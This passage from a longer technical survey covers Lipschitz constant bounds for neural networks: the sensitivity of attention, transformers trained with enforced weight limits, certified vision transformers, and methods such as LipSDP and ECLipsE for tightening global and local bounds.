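With t = 10, moving x₁ from 0 to 0.1 raises f₁ from 5 to 7.32. The slope can be this high only over a short stretch, because a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest token. As t grows, the steep stretch narrows in proportion to 1/t, but a Lipschitz constant must bound the slope everywhere, including there. The same argument works for vectors and any nonzero weight matrices, and adding biases to the queries and keys does not bound the slope.

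### Limiting the size of the inputs

Attention does have a finite constant if its tokens cannot be arbitrarily long. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that when every token has length at most R, the constant of one attention head is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n), where A = KᵀQ/√k.

When ‖A‖R² is large, this is about 3.5 · ‖V‖ · ‖A‖ · R² · √n. The R² reflects the variance in the two-token example. The √n comes from measuring distance over the whole sequence. If every token puts nearly all its attention weight on the same token, moving that token by δ moves all n averages by about δ, a total distance of about √n · δ.

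The growth with √n is unavoidable. Castin and colleagues prove that when V is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 unless the sequence is very long, which for the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2 means more than about e²⁰⁰ tokens. But this lower bound doesn't contain R. For the token sizes and weights in those models, the upper bound is at least 700 times larger, and the true constant could be anywhere in between.

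At most inputs, attention is much less sensitive to small changes than in the worst case. Scaling up a typical sequence makes each token's attention weights concentrate on a single token, and small changes to the input then barely alter the weights. The Jacobian norm levels off at no more than ‖V‖√n, whatever R is. In the two-token example, the norm keeps growing only because x₁ = 0 makes the scores tie. Random tokens almost never produce exact ties, but a bound for all tokens up to length R must cover them.

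Castin and colleagues also measured Jacobian norms on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, the norm grew roughly as n^(1/4), so it about doubled when the sequence was 16 times as long. On inputs they constructed to make the norm large, it grew as √n, as the theory predicts. In pretrained GPT-2, the norm on real text could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer sequences also had larger token vectors.

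Such bounds hold only for tokens of limited size. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that this matters little in practice, because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. That is enough for the first layer, but in later layers the size limit depends on all the weights before them, as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* points out. Placing normalization before attention gives every layer a known limit, but it also multiplies the bound by normalization's own factor, which can be up to about 316 for layer normalization.

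### Measuring the worst token

The factor √n disappears if one measures a change to the sequence by its largest effect on any single token. A weighted average of several changes is never larger than the largest of them. Emadi uses this norm, taking the size of a token to be its root mean square (RMS), which is its length divided by √d for d coordinates. If no token has size above B, the constant of attention with several heads is at most

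‖W_O‖ · Σₕ ‖Vₕ‖ · (1 + (2dB²/√k) · ‖Qₕ‖ · ‖Kₕ‖),

where the sum runs over the heads and W_O is the matrix that combines their outputs.

The bound no longer depends on the sequence length, but it still depends on the width d. With BERT's dimensions (768 coordinates and 12 heads of size 64), it is 2,316 even if B and all the matrix norms are 1. Using this value in Emadi's rule for complete layers raises the bound for 12 layers from about 10⁶⁰ to about 10¹⁰⁰. Converting the result back to Euclidean distances can increase it by another factor of √n.

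A local bound can use the actual attention weights at a given input. Emadi proves that softmax is most sensitive when the tokens split into two groups of equal total weight. If p is the weight of one group in the most even split, the sensitivity is proportional to θ = 4p(1 − p). θ is 1 for an even split and 0.36 when a single token has weight 0.9. The local bound multiplies the second term in the formula by the largest θ in each head.

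Emadi trained three models with 774 million parameters for 2,000 steps. Attention concentrated on fewer tokens, with the average largest weight rising from 0.01 to 0.17, but the median θ stayed above 0.99 in every layer sampled because even fairly concentrated weights usually allow a nearly even split. Some tokens had much lower values, but these don't tighten a bound that depends on the largest θ in the head. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) also derives a local bound from the attention weights. Emadi notes that such earlier local bounds do not directly cover complete transformer layers.

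### L2 and cosine attention

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proposes replacing the dot product with a negative squared distance, making the score −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖²/√k. Distant tokens then get almost no weight. In the two-token example, the slope still contains the variance, now multiplied by 2, but the weight on the second token falls so quickly as t grows that the variance never exceeds 0.23.

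Many distant tokens can still have a large combined weight. If n − 1 tokens lie at distance √ln(n − 1) from x₁, they get half the weight between them, and the variance is ln(n − 1)/4. The constant therefore grows with the sequence length, but the paper proves that it grows no faster than about √n · ln n. For 1,000 tokens and heads of size 64, the bound is about 74 when the factor for the weight matrices is 1.

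This L2 attention is Lipschitz if the query and key matrices are equal, but not in general. The paper tested how much this restriction worsens character-level language modelling, using a fixed learning rate. The table gives the lowest test loss for each type of attention across the depths tried.

| Attention | Best test loss | Layers in best model | Loss with 2 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.017 | 8 | 1.061 |
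| L2, equal query and key matrices | 1.008 | 12 | 1.168 |
| L2, divided by its bound | 1.029 | 16 | 1.246 |

The shallow L2 models were clearly worse than the shallow dot-product models, but adding layers could make up the difference. The dot-product models did not train with more than 10 layers, while both L2 versions trained with 18. Careful learning-rate scheduling would have helped the dot-product models.

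LipsFormer, the vision transformer with CenterNorm, uses cosine attention instead. It rescales queries, keys and values to roughly unit length, so the scores cannot exceed a fixed number τ. The rescaling is steep for very short vectors, so a small constant ε has to limit the slope, as in layer normalization. The largest term in LipsFormer's bound is 2N(N − 1) · τ · ‖K‖/√ε. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) evaluates this term with N = 128, τ = 12 and ε = 10⁻⁶, which gives 390 million times ‖K‖ for each attention layer. The paper also reports that LipsFormer's official code sets ε to 0, which may rule out a finite bound.

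### Certified vision transformers

A finite Lipschitz constant can still be too large to certify anything. *LipShiFT* compares its model with CertViT, an earlier vision transformer that uses L2 attention. The LipShiFT model has no attention and instead shifts some of each patch's features to neighbouring patches, which only rearranges numbers and so cannot increase distances. The table gives certified accuracy for perturbations of length 36/255, or about 0.14.

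| Dataset | CertViT: accuracy | CertViT: certified | LipShiFT: accuracy | LipShiFT: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.1% | 33.1% | 71.8% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.2% | 9.1% | 43.3% | 34.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.3% | 2.3% | 36.2% | 28.1% |

The two models are about equally accurate on unperturbed images, but LipShiFT certifies far more of them. Attention may not be the only reason, since LipShiFT also trains with a loss that favors certifiable answers, while CertViT constrains the weights of a pretrained model. Even without attention, LipShiFT does not reach the certified accuracy of the best convolutional networks. It certifies 65.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.0% for a LiResNet with the same number of parameters, when both train on additional generated images.

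LipShiFT's figures may also be somewhat too high. At test time, the method multiplies the network's bound by one minus the dropout rate, the share of activations that training randomly sets to zero. This is valid only if the network's activations are shrunk by the same factor at test time, and PyTorch's standard dropout does not shrink them.

### Language models with an enforced bound

Newhouse and colleagues trained whole transformers while limiting the norm of every weight matrix. They removed layer normalization and made two other changes, both taken from earlier work by Large and colleagues. The first is to divide the attention scores by k instead of √k, where k is the number of entries in each query or key. The dot product of a query and key of RMS size 1 can be as large as k, so dividing by k keeps their score between −1 and 1. In the worst-token norm, attention as a function of queries,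 keys and values then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, if none of them has size above 1. For larger vectors, the bound is the size of the values times the larger of the query and key sizes. They also divide the output by 3, because the queries, keys and values are all computed from the same tokens.

The second change replaces the residual sum x + f(x) with the average (1 − α)x + αf(x), where α is one divided by the number of branches. If L is the bound before a branch, the bound after it is

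L · (1 − α + α · Lip(f)).

A branch with Lipschitz constant 1 leaves the bound unchanged. If each of 24 branches has constant 10, the bound grows by a factor of about 2,100, whereas the usual factor of 1 + Lip(f) per branch would give about 10²⁵.

Without normalization, nothing resets the size of the tokens. Newhouse and colleagues therefore start from token embeddings of size at most 1, bound how large the activations can become in each layer, and use those limits to bound attention. For the feedforward branches, they divide GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, so that its Lipschitz constant is 1. Their formula for the branch's Lipschitz constant mistakenly divides by 1.1289 again. With 12 feedforward branches, the extra division makes the final bound at most about 4 times too small, which hardly matters for the largest bounds below.

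### Seven ways to limit the weights

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods of controlling the weights, using a rescaled spectral norm. The table gives the results for small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, a recent optimizer. The last column compares each method's best accuracy with that of weight decay.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Keeps a set limit? | Accuracy |
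|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all by the same fraction | Yes | Baseline |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks the largest | No | Within 4% |
| Spectral normalization | Rescales all to bring the largest to the limit | Yes | Within 1% |
| Stiefel projection | Pushes all towards the same value | Yes | Within 4% |
| Spectral hammer | Sets the largest to the limit | No | Within 4% |
| Spectral soft cap | Lowers mainly the large ones | Yes | Within 1% |
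| Spectral hard cap | Lowers those above the limit | Yes | Within 1% |

In 2,400 training runs on images and Shakespeare's text, Muon reached lower losses with lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the more common optimizer. This is probably because the spectral norm of a Muon update never exceeds the learning rate η. With weight decay λ, a weight norm w can grow to at most w(1 − λη) + η in one step, so it cannot pass 1/λ. AdamW's updates have no such limit. Only the spectral hammer made AdamW competitive, and that method doesn't guarantee a bound.

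A transformer with a small bound can still do well on an easy task. One with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in held-out Shakespeare text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline that was trained with AdamW and may not have been carefully tuned.

### From 10 to 10²⁶⁴

Newhouse and colleagues then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. The baseline comes from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly. The bounds use the worst-token norm, except LipsFormer's, which uses the Euclidean norm.

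| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer, adapted to text | None | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
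| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

With weight norms of 1, the bound hardly grows from layer to layer, and most of its final value comes from multiplying the output scores by 8. But this model predicts little more than half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Matching the baseline required weight norms of up to 16 and four times as much training text. The same architecture diverged without limits on its weights, so the constraints stabilized training even where the bound was useless for certification.

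The bound is so large mainly because the limits on activation size compound across layers. With weight norms of 16, a feedforward branch could enlarge a token by a factor of up to 227, or about 10 after averaging with the skip path. Twelve such branches could enlarge activations by a factor of 10¹². The attention bound multiplies the size of the values by the size of the queries or keys, so it grows with the square of the activation size. In the last attention layer, that square alone can exceed 10²⁰.

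On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was only 160, far below the sizes that the bound allows for. Newhouse and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the bound may be loose. But even if we could prove that no query, key or value ever exceeds 160, the same rules with weight norms of 16 would still give a bound of nearly 10⁸⁰.

Small activations also don't imply a small Lipschitz constant. The function sin(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope of 1,000 at zero. One batch of ordinary text is weak evidence about unusual inputs, where the network may be much steeper.

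The largest activations of the two models are hard to compare, because Newhouse and colleagues replaced the baseline's squared ReLU with GELU and removed normalization. In the baseline, squaring turns an input of about 385 into the reported maximum of 148,480, and normalization layers can shrink such numbers again, so the figure does not show that the baseline is about 1,000 times more sensitive. Newhouse and colleagues do not report Jacobian norms for either model, so the looseness factor of the 10²⁶⁴ bound is unknown. Castin and colleagues computed such norms for single attention layers by power iteration, without writing out the Jacobian, and the same method could give an empirical lower bound for the whole model.

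## How far can a global bound be tightened after training?

After training, one can often compute a smaller upper bound than the layer-by-layer product. The methods range from rescaling the neurons, which takes seconds, to semidefinite programming, which takes minutes for networks with only a few thousand neurons. On small trained networks, they usually reduce the bound by a factor of 1.5 to 8. The result is within about 2% of the true constant in one case, but still more than 100 times too large in others.

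### Rescaling the neurons

Diagonal rescaling leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, so the product for any rescaled version is also a valid bound for the original. The best bound of this kind is the smallest value of

‖W_L Λ_{L−1}‖ · ‖Λ_{L−1}⁻¹ W_{L−1} Λ_{L−2}‖ ⋯ ‖Λ₁⁻¹ W₁‖,

where Λ_k is a diagonal matrix with one positive number for each neuron in hidden layer k.

Kuang and colleagues note that the formula also works for activations such as tanh, although rescaling a tanh network would change its function. The activations affect the Jacobian only through their slopes, which form the diagonal matrices D_k. Diagonal matrices commute, so Λ_k D_k Λ_k⁻¹ equals D_k, and inserting Λ_k and Λ_k⁻¹ doesn't change the Jacobian.

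They tested the method on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST to at least 97% accuracy. They searched for the best factors with a standard optimizer. For comparison, they ran a semidefinite method from *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024), explained below.

| Method | Bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 26.78 | – |
| Product after rescaling | 21.94 | 31 seconds |
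| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 minutes 46 seconds |

Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. Kuang and colleagues add that the difference between the two methods almost disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimizer, but give no figures. They also don't give a lower bound, so the looseness factor of the 17.88 bound is unknown.

### Maximizing over one layer of switches at a time

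SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's method, reduces the excess from misaligned directions. It starts from the singular value decomposition W_k = U_k Σ_k V_kᵀ, where U_k and V_k are orthogonal and Σ_k is the diagonal matrix of singular values. In the Jacobian, the factor V_{k+1}ᵀ D_k U_k then describes how well one layer's output directions match the directions the next layer stretches.

SeqLip splits the singular values of each inner layer into two square roots and assigns one to the activation layer on each side. The bound is the product, over all activation layers, of

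max ‖S_{k+1} V_{k+1}ᵀ D_k U_k S_k‖.

Here S_k is the square root of Σ_k for inner layers and Σ_k itself for the first and last layers. The maximum is over all diagonal matrices D_k with entries between 0 and 1. Each maximum involves only one layer of switches, so with 20 neurons per layer a computer can try all of the roughly one million on/off patterns for each layer.

A stack of k misaligned pairs diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2) has a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is 4ᵏ, while the SeqLip bound is 2 for every k ≥ 2.

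Scaman and Virmaux also trained networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search approximates the true constant well.

| Layers | Product | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

With ten layers, SeqLip makes the bound eight times smaller, but it is still about 140 times the steepest slope on the grid.

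Wider layers have too many patterns to try each one, so Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which can stop before it reaches the maximum. For large layers, they also keep only the 200 largest singular values. Both shortcuts can make the result too small, so it is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Xu and Sivaranjani leave SeqLip out of their comparisons for this reason. With these shortcuts, the estimate for AlexNet fell from 36 million to 5.5 million. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, it fell from 4.5 million to 820,000, while the largest slope found by searching was 108.

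### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) analyses all the layers together. Its method, LipSDP, uses the fact that the activation's slope always lies in a fixed interval, a property called slope restriction. For ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, it uses the interval from 0 to 1.

Take a network with one hidden layer and compare two inputs that differ by Δx. The inputs to the hidden neurons differ by Δv = W₁Δx, and their outputs by some vector Δh. Because of the slope restriction, each Δhᵢ has the same sign as Δvᵢ and is no larger in size, so

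Δhᵢ · (Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

Multiply this inequality by 2tᵢ for any tᵢ ≥ 0 and add up the results for all neurons. If T is the diagonal matrix of the tᵢ, this gives

2Δhᵀ T (W₁Δx − Δh) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by W₂Δh. To prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ, one has to show that ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² is never negative. It is enough to show that

ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ 2Δhᵀ T (W₁Δx − Δh)

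for all vectors Δx and Δh, including pairs that the network never produces. For the pairs it does produce, the right-hand side is at least 0, so the left-hand side is too.

Both sides are quadratic in Δx and Δh, so the condition holds exactly when a certain symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its top row of blocks is ρI and −W₁ᵀT, and its bottom row is −TW₁ and 2T − W₂ᵀW₂. The entries are linear in ρ and T, so minimizing ρ is a semidefinite program, and a solver can find the global minimum. A deeper network requires the inequalities for the neurons in every layer, and each additional layer adds a row and column of blocks to the matrix.

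### Two networks by hand

LipSDP is exact for the two-neuron network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Here W₁ is the column (1, −1) and W₂ is the row (1, 1). By symmetry, both neurons can have the same multiplier t. The block 2T − W₂ᵀW₂ has eigenvalue 2t − 2 along (1, 1) and 2t along (1, −1), so t must be at least 1. W₁ points along (1, −1) and has squared length 2. The worst Δh for a given Δx then leaves the condition

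ρ ≥ t² · 2/(2t) = t.

The best choice is t = 1, which gives ρ = 1 and a bound of 1. The product is 2.

For x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), W₂ is (1, −1) instead. It points the same way as W₁, and the eigenvalue in that direction is now 2t − 2. The condition becomes

ρ ≥ t² · 2/(2t − 2) = t²/(t − 1).

The right-hand side is smallest at t = 2, where it equals 4. The bound is therefore 2, the same as the product, although the true constant is 1.

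The inequalities allow each neuron any slope between 0 and 1, whatever the other neurons do. They therefore don't rule out both neurons being on at once, which never happens but would give the second network a slope of 2. The matrix inequality also doesn't include the biases, because they cancel when one takes differences.

LipSDP's bound is therefore at least the largest Jacobian norm over all on/off patterns, including those that never occur. It is also at most the best rescaled product. Syed and Hu show that the product corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers, and Kuang and colleagues note that rescaling a network does not change LipSDP's result if each neuron has its own multiplier.

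If LipSDP used only the fact that the slopes lie between −1 and 1, the inequality for each neuron would be Δvᵢ² − Δhᵢ² ≥ 0, and the same derivation would give exactly the best rescaled product. All of LipSDP's improvement over rescaling therefore comes from the fact that slopes cannot be negative. In the MNIST experiment, this fact reduces the bound from 21.94 to 17.88.

### Versions of LipSDP and their cost

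LipSDP-Neuron, the version used above, has one multiplier for each neuron. LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which makes it faster but less accurate when the neurons have very different scales. For the misaligned pair diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), the product of the layers' spectral norms is 4, LipSDP-Layer gives a bound of 2.125, and LipSDP-Neuron gives the true value of 1.

A third version, LipSDP-Network, is not a valid bound, although Fazlyab and colleagues present it as the most accurate. It adds an inequality for every pair of neurons, assuming that the difference between two neurons' changes also obeys the slope restriction. Suppose a change to the network's input raises one neuron's input from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to −1. Both inputs rise by 1, so the assumption implies that both outputs change equally. But the first ReLU's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0. Xu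 and Sivaranjani cite a counterexample that Pauli and colleagues published in 2021, and use only the other two versions.

For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues kept the time to 12 minutes for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons by splitting it into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds. Multiplying the bounds brings back the excess from misalignment between blocks.

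### Splitting off the linear part

LipLT uses the slope restriction without semidefinite programming. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes its main step, called loop transformation, as an intermediate approach between the product and LipSDP. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For ReLU, the split is

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The remainder |z|/2 has a Lipschitz constant of only ½. A network with one hidden layer and no biases therefore computes ½W₂W₁x plus a term whose Lipschitz constant is at most ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖. Biases only shift the remainder's input and add a constant, so in either case the bound is

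½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

For |x|, W₂W₁ is 0 and the bound is 1. For x, W₂W₁ is 2 and the bound is 2. LipSDP gives the same two bounds.

In a deeper network, one can make the same split at every activation layer, but this requires the norm of every product of consecutive weight matrices, which is 55 norms for ten layers. It also can't reduce the product of the layers' norms by more than a factor of 2 per activation layer, because the term containing only remainders is always present. For the ten-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux trained, where that product is 19,248, the resulting bound could not be below about 38, which is still more than twice the steepest slope on their grid.

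### Passing an ellipsoid from layer to layer

The product bound describes the possible changes after each layer by a single number, the radius of a ball that contains them all. ECLipsE uses an ellipsoid instead, which also records the directions in which the change can be large. It starts with M₀ = I. For each hidden layer, it chooses a positive diagonal matrix Λ_k and computes

M_k = Λ_k − ¼ Λ_k W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k.

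Kuang and colleagues show that if all the matrices M_k have only positive eigenvalues, then Δh_kᵀ M_k Δh_k never increases from one layer to the next, where Δh_k is the change in the output of layer k. At the input, this quantity is ‖Δx‖². The final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W_L M_{L−1}⁻¹ W_Lᵀ.

With the best possible matrices Λ_k, this calculation gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron. ECLipsE chooses these matrices one layer at a time, using a small semidefinite program that includes only the next weight matrix, so its bound can be slightly larger. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses no semidefinite programs and sets Λ_k to the identity times 2/‖W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ‖.

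The table shows what these methods give for three small networks.

| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | diag(2, ½), then diag(½, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Product after rescaling | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 2 | 2.87 |
| LipLT | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 1 | 2 | 2.13 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| True constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a network with n hidden layers of m neurons each, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP, nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth therefore multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP but only by 2 for the other two. They compared the methods on random networks, using a laptop.

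| Network | Product | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 100 neurons | 0.346 | 0.310 (0.07 s) | 0.276 (36 s) | 0.276 (789 s) |
| 50 layers of 20 neurons | 49.7 | 30.9 (0.006 s) | 19.0 (17 s) | 18.9 (83 s) |
| 100 layers of 100 neurons | 95.3 | 74.6 (0.19 s) | 57.7 (189 s) | Over 15 minutes |

ECLipsE's bounds are very close to LipSDP-Neuron's where both methods finish, but ECLipsE is still slow on wide networks. With 50 layers, it did not finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds at a width of 1,000. Xu and Sivaranjani also tried LipDiff, which solves the semidefinite program with a simpler, gradient-based optimizer on graphics processors. On one 50-layer network, its bound was 2.6 million times larger than the product.

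The improvements in the table are surprisingly small. For the network with 100 layers, ECLipsE's bound is only 1.7 times smaller than the product, whereas Kuang and colleagues cite a random 100-layer network from Fazlyab and colleagues for which the product was more than 10²⁰ times too large. Both teams describe their weights as normally distributed. The improvements might be small because the weights in the table's networks had a positive mean. The directions that the layers stretch most would then nearly coincide, leaving little looseness from misalignment to remove.

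The final ellipsoid contains more information than the Lipschitz constant, and the extra information can matter when a network controls a physical system. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar layer-by-layer calculation with a model of the system instead of first reducing the network to one number. The size of the final matrix inequality doesn't depend on the network's depth.

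### Better formulas without semidefinite programs

Syed and Hu improve ECLipsE-Fast by choosing the matrices Λ_k differently. Their simplest change is to multiply each matrix by a constant c between 0 and 2, where c = 1 gives ECLipsE-Fast. For the |x| network, the bound is √(2/c), which approaches the true value of 1 as c approaches 2. For the x network, it is 2/√(c(2 − c)), which is smallest at c = 1 and grows without limit as c approaches 2. The best c therefore depends on the network, and Syed and Hu find it by search.

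Three other formulas give each neuron its own multiplier, either by summing the absolute values in each row of W_k M_{k−1}⁻¹ W_kᵀ or by treating that matrix's diagonal separately. All of the formulas give valid bounds, so one can compute them all and keep the smallest.

For an MNIST network with three layers, the best formula lowered the bound from 18.79 to 17.32 at a width of 100 and from 19.92 to 18.92 at a width of 400. For the random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the best formula used plain row sums and gave 67.6, compared with 74.6 for ECLipsE-Fast and 57.7 for the slower ECLipsE. A variant with weighted row sums gave 91.3, nearly as large as the layer-by-layer product.

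### Convolutional and residual networks

These methods can handle a convolution if it is written as an ordinary weight matrix, as Fazlyab and colleagues suggest, but the matrices quickly become too large. The first convolution in ResNet50 produces 64 channels of 112 × 112 numbers, or 802,816 numbers. The matrix M₁ for this layer alone would have about 6.4 × 10¹¹ entries and take up 2.6 terabytes.

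Pauli and colleagues avoid this in their 2024 paper by treating a network's layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system and a convolution as a system that moves across the image. Their method also covers skip connections. It produced the whole-network bounds discussed earlier, which were about two and three times smaller than the products for two 18-layer residual networks. Both networks are far smaller than ResNet50, and none of the results described here cover a network that large.

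### How close the bounds are to the true constant

Most of these papers compare their bounds with the product rather than the true constant, so a bound 40% below the product could be almost exact or still a million times too large. Neither Xu and Sivaranjani nor Syed and Hu report lower bounds.

Xu and Sivaranjani report even smaller values from CPLip, an older method by Combettes and Pesquet, and call them the most accurate for small networks. However, these values are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's for every network where both methods finished, which suggests that a factor of 2 is missing.

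Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that LipSDP is nearly exact for their MNIST networks because its bounds are close to ‖W_L ⋯ W₁‖, which they call a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. But for a ReLU network this norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its true constant is 1, but the norm is 2. The norm is a lower bound on LipSDP's result, because LipSDP's inequalities allow all slopes to equal 1. The comparison therefore suggests that no method based only on slope restriction could do much better on those networks, but their true constants could still be much smaller.

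Pauli and colleagues report lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of their two residual networks. These show that the upper bound for the fully connected network is at most about 2% too high, but the upper bound for the convolutional network could be anywhere from nearly exact to nearly seven times too large.

Pintore and Després compared several bounds with the true Lipschitz constants of their networks that approximate x². One bound equals the true constant when the network uses the first formula for the hat function. With the second formula, it grows linearly with depth, while the other bounds they tested grow exponentially. The true constant stays below 2 with either formula.

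### What slope restriction leaves out

Biases can make LipSDP's bound arbitrarily loose. For the ReLU network from Theorem 2.2, with d hidden neurons, LipSDP gives d/2. This is the smallest bound that holds for all biases, but the true constant is 0 when the biases are equal. Kuang and colleagues point out that such errors can compound from layer to layer, so the looseness can grow exponentially with depth.

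A correct bound may also depend on the exact range of a neuron's values. Kuang and colleagues describe a construction of the form

1,000,000 · ReLU(1 − ReLU(z − 5)),

where z is the output of an earlier neuron. This expression has a slope of −1,000,000 when z is between 5 and 6, and is constant otherwise. Whether the factor of a million belongs in the Lipschitz constant depends on whether any input to the network can bring z into that interval, and this question is NP-hard in general.

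*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network to within a factor of 22/21, or about 5%, is NP-hard even when the network has only one input. The proof encodes a logic problem in a network whose depth grows with the number of variables in that problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee this accuracy on every such network.

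In October 2026, Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler presented a method in *Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation*. According to Kuang and colleagues, it combines semidefinite programming with an exponential-time algorithm, which reduces some of these problems. A method that tracks two copies of the network, one for each input, can in principle use the biases, because they cancel only when a method tracks just the difference between the copies.

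Narrowing the slope intervals can also tighten the bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* allows a different interval for each neuron, so a neuron that is always off can have a slope of exactly 0. This seldom helps a global bound, because some input usually turns the neuron on. It helps more when the bound only has to hold in a small region, where many more neurons stay on or off throughout.

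## What is gained by bounding only a region of inputs?

A global bound must hold even for inputs that look nothing like the data, where almost any neuron might be on. In a small region around one image, many neurons cannot switch on or off. A ReLU whose input stays negative throughout the region has slope 0, and one whose input stays positive has slope 1. Using these known slopes can lower the bound by orders of magnitude, and in a small enough region the bound becomes exact. But it covers only the inputs around that image, so the calculation must be repeated for every image.

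### Finding the neurons that cannot switch

One can find these neurons by computing a range for each neuron's input. Suppose coordinate j of a layer's input lies within rⱼ of cⱼ. If the layer has weights W and biases b, the input to neuron i lies within Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| rⱼ of (Wc + b)ᵢ. The neuron is off throughout the region if this range is entirely below zero, and on throughout the region if it is entirely above zero. Applying ReLU to both ends of the range gives the range of the neuron's output, which is used to compute the ranges for the next layer.

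The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so its true constant is 1, but the product is 2, and LipSDP also gives 2. If inputs are restricted to within 1 of x = 3, the second neuron's input, −x, lies between −4 and −2, so that neuron is off. Deleting its row from W₁ and its column from W₂ leaves a single weight of 1 in each, and the product falls to 1. The same happens for any radius below 3. With a radius of 4, the region runs from −1 to 7, either neuron could be on, and the bound is 2 again.

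Deleting rows and columns never raises a matrix's spectral norm. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this to prove that the product of the reduced matrices' norms never exceeds the global product, though it may not be lower. If W₁ is diag(10, 1), its norm falls to 1 when the first neuron is off but stays at 10 when only the second is off.

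Neurons that are always on can also tighten the bound. If no neuron in a layer can switch within the region, the layer acts as a linear map, and one can multiply the weight matrices on either side of it before taking the norm. For the misaligned pair diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2), the product of the norms is 4, but near any input with two positive coordinates the merged matrix is the identity, which has norm 1.

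The ranges also depend on the biases, which LipSDP ignores. In the network from Theorem 2.2 with all biases equal to 1, the output is always 0, but LipSDP gives a bound of d/2 for d hidden neurons. Near x = 3, every neuron is on and W₂W₁ is 0, so the local bound is also 0.

However, the ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose two neurons both compute x and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if x lies between 1 and 3, subtracting the ranges gives −2 to 2. Such errors build up with depth, so a neuron that never switches may still have a computed range that allows switching.

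### Propagating bounds through the Jacobian

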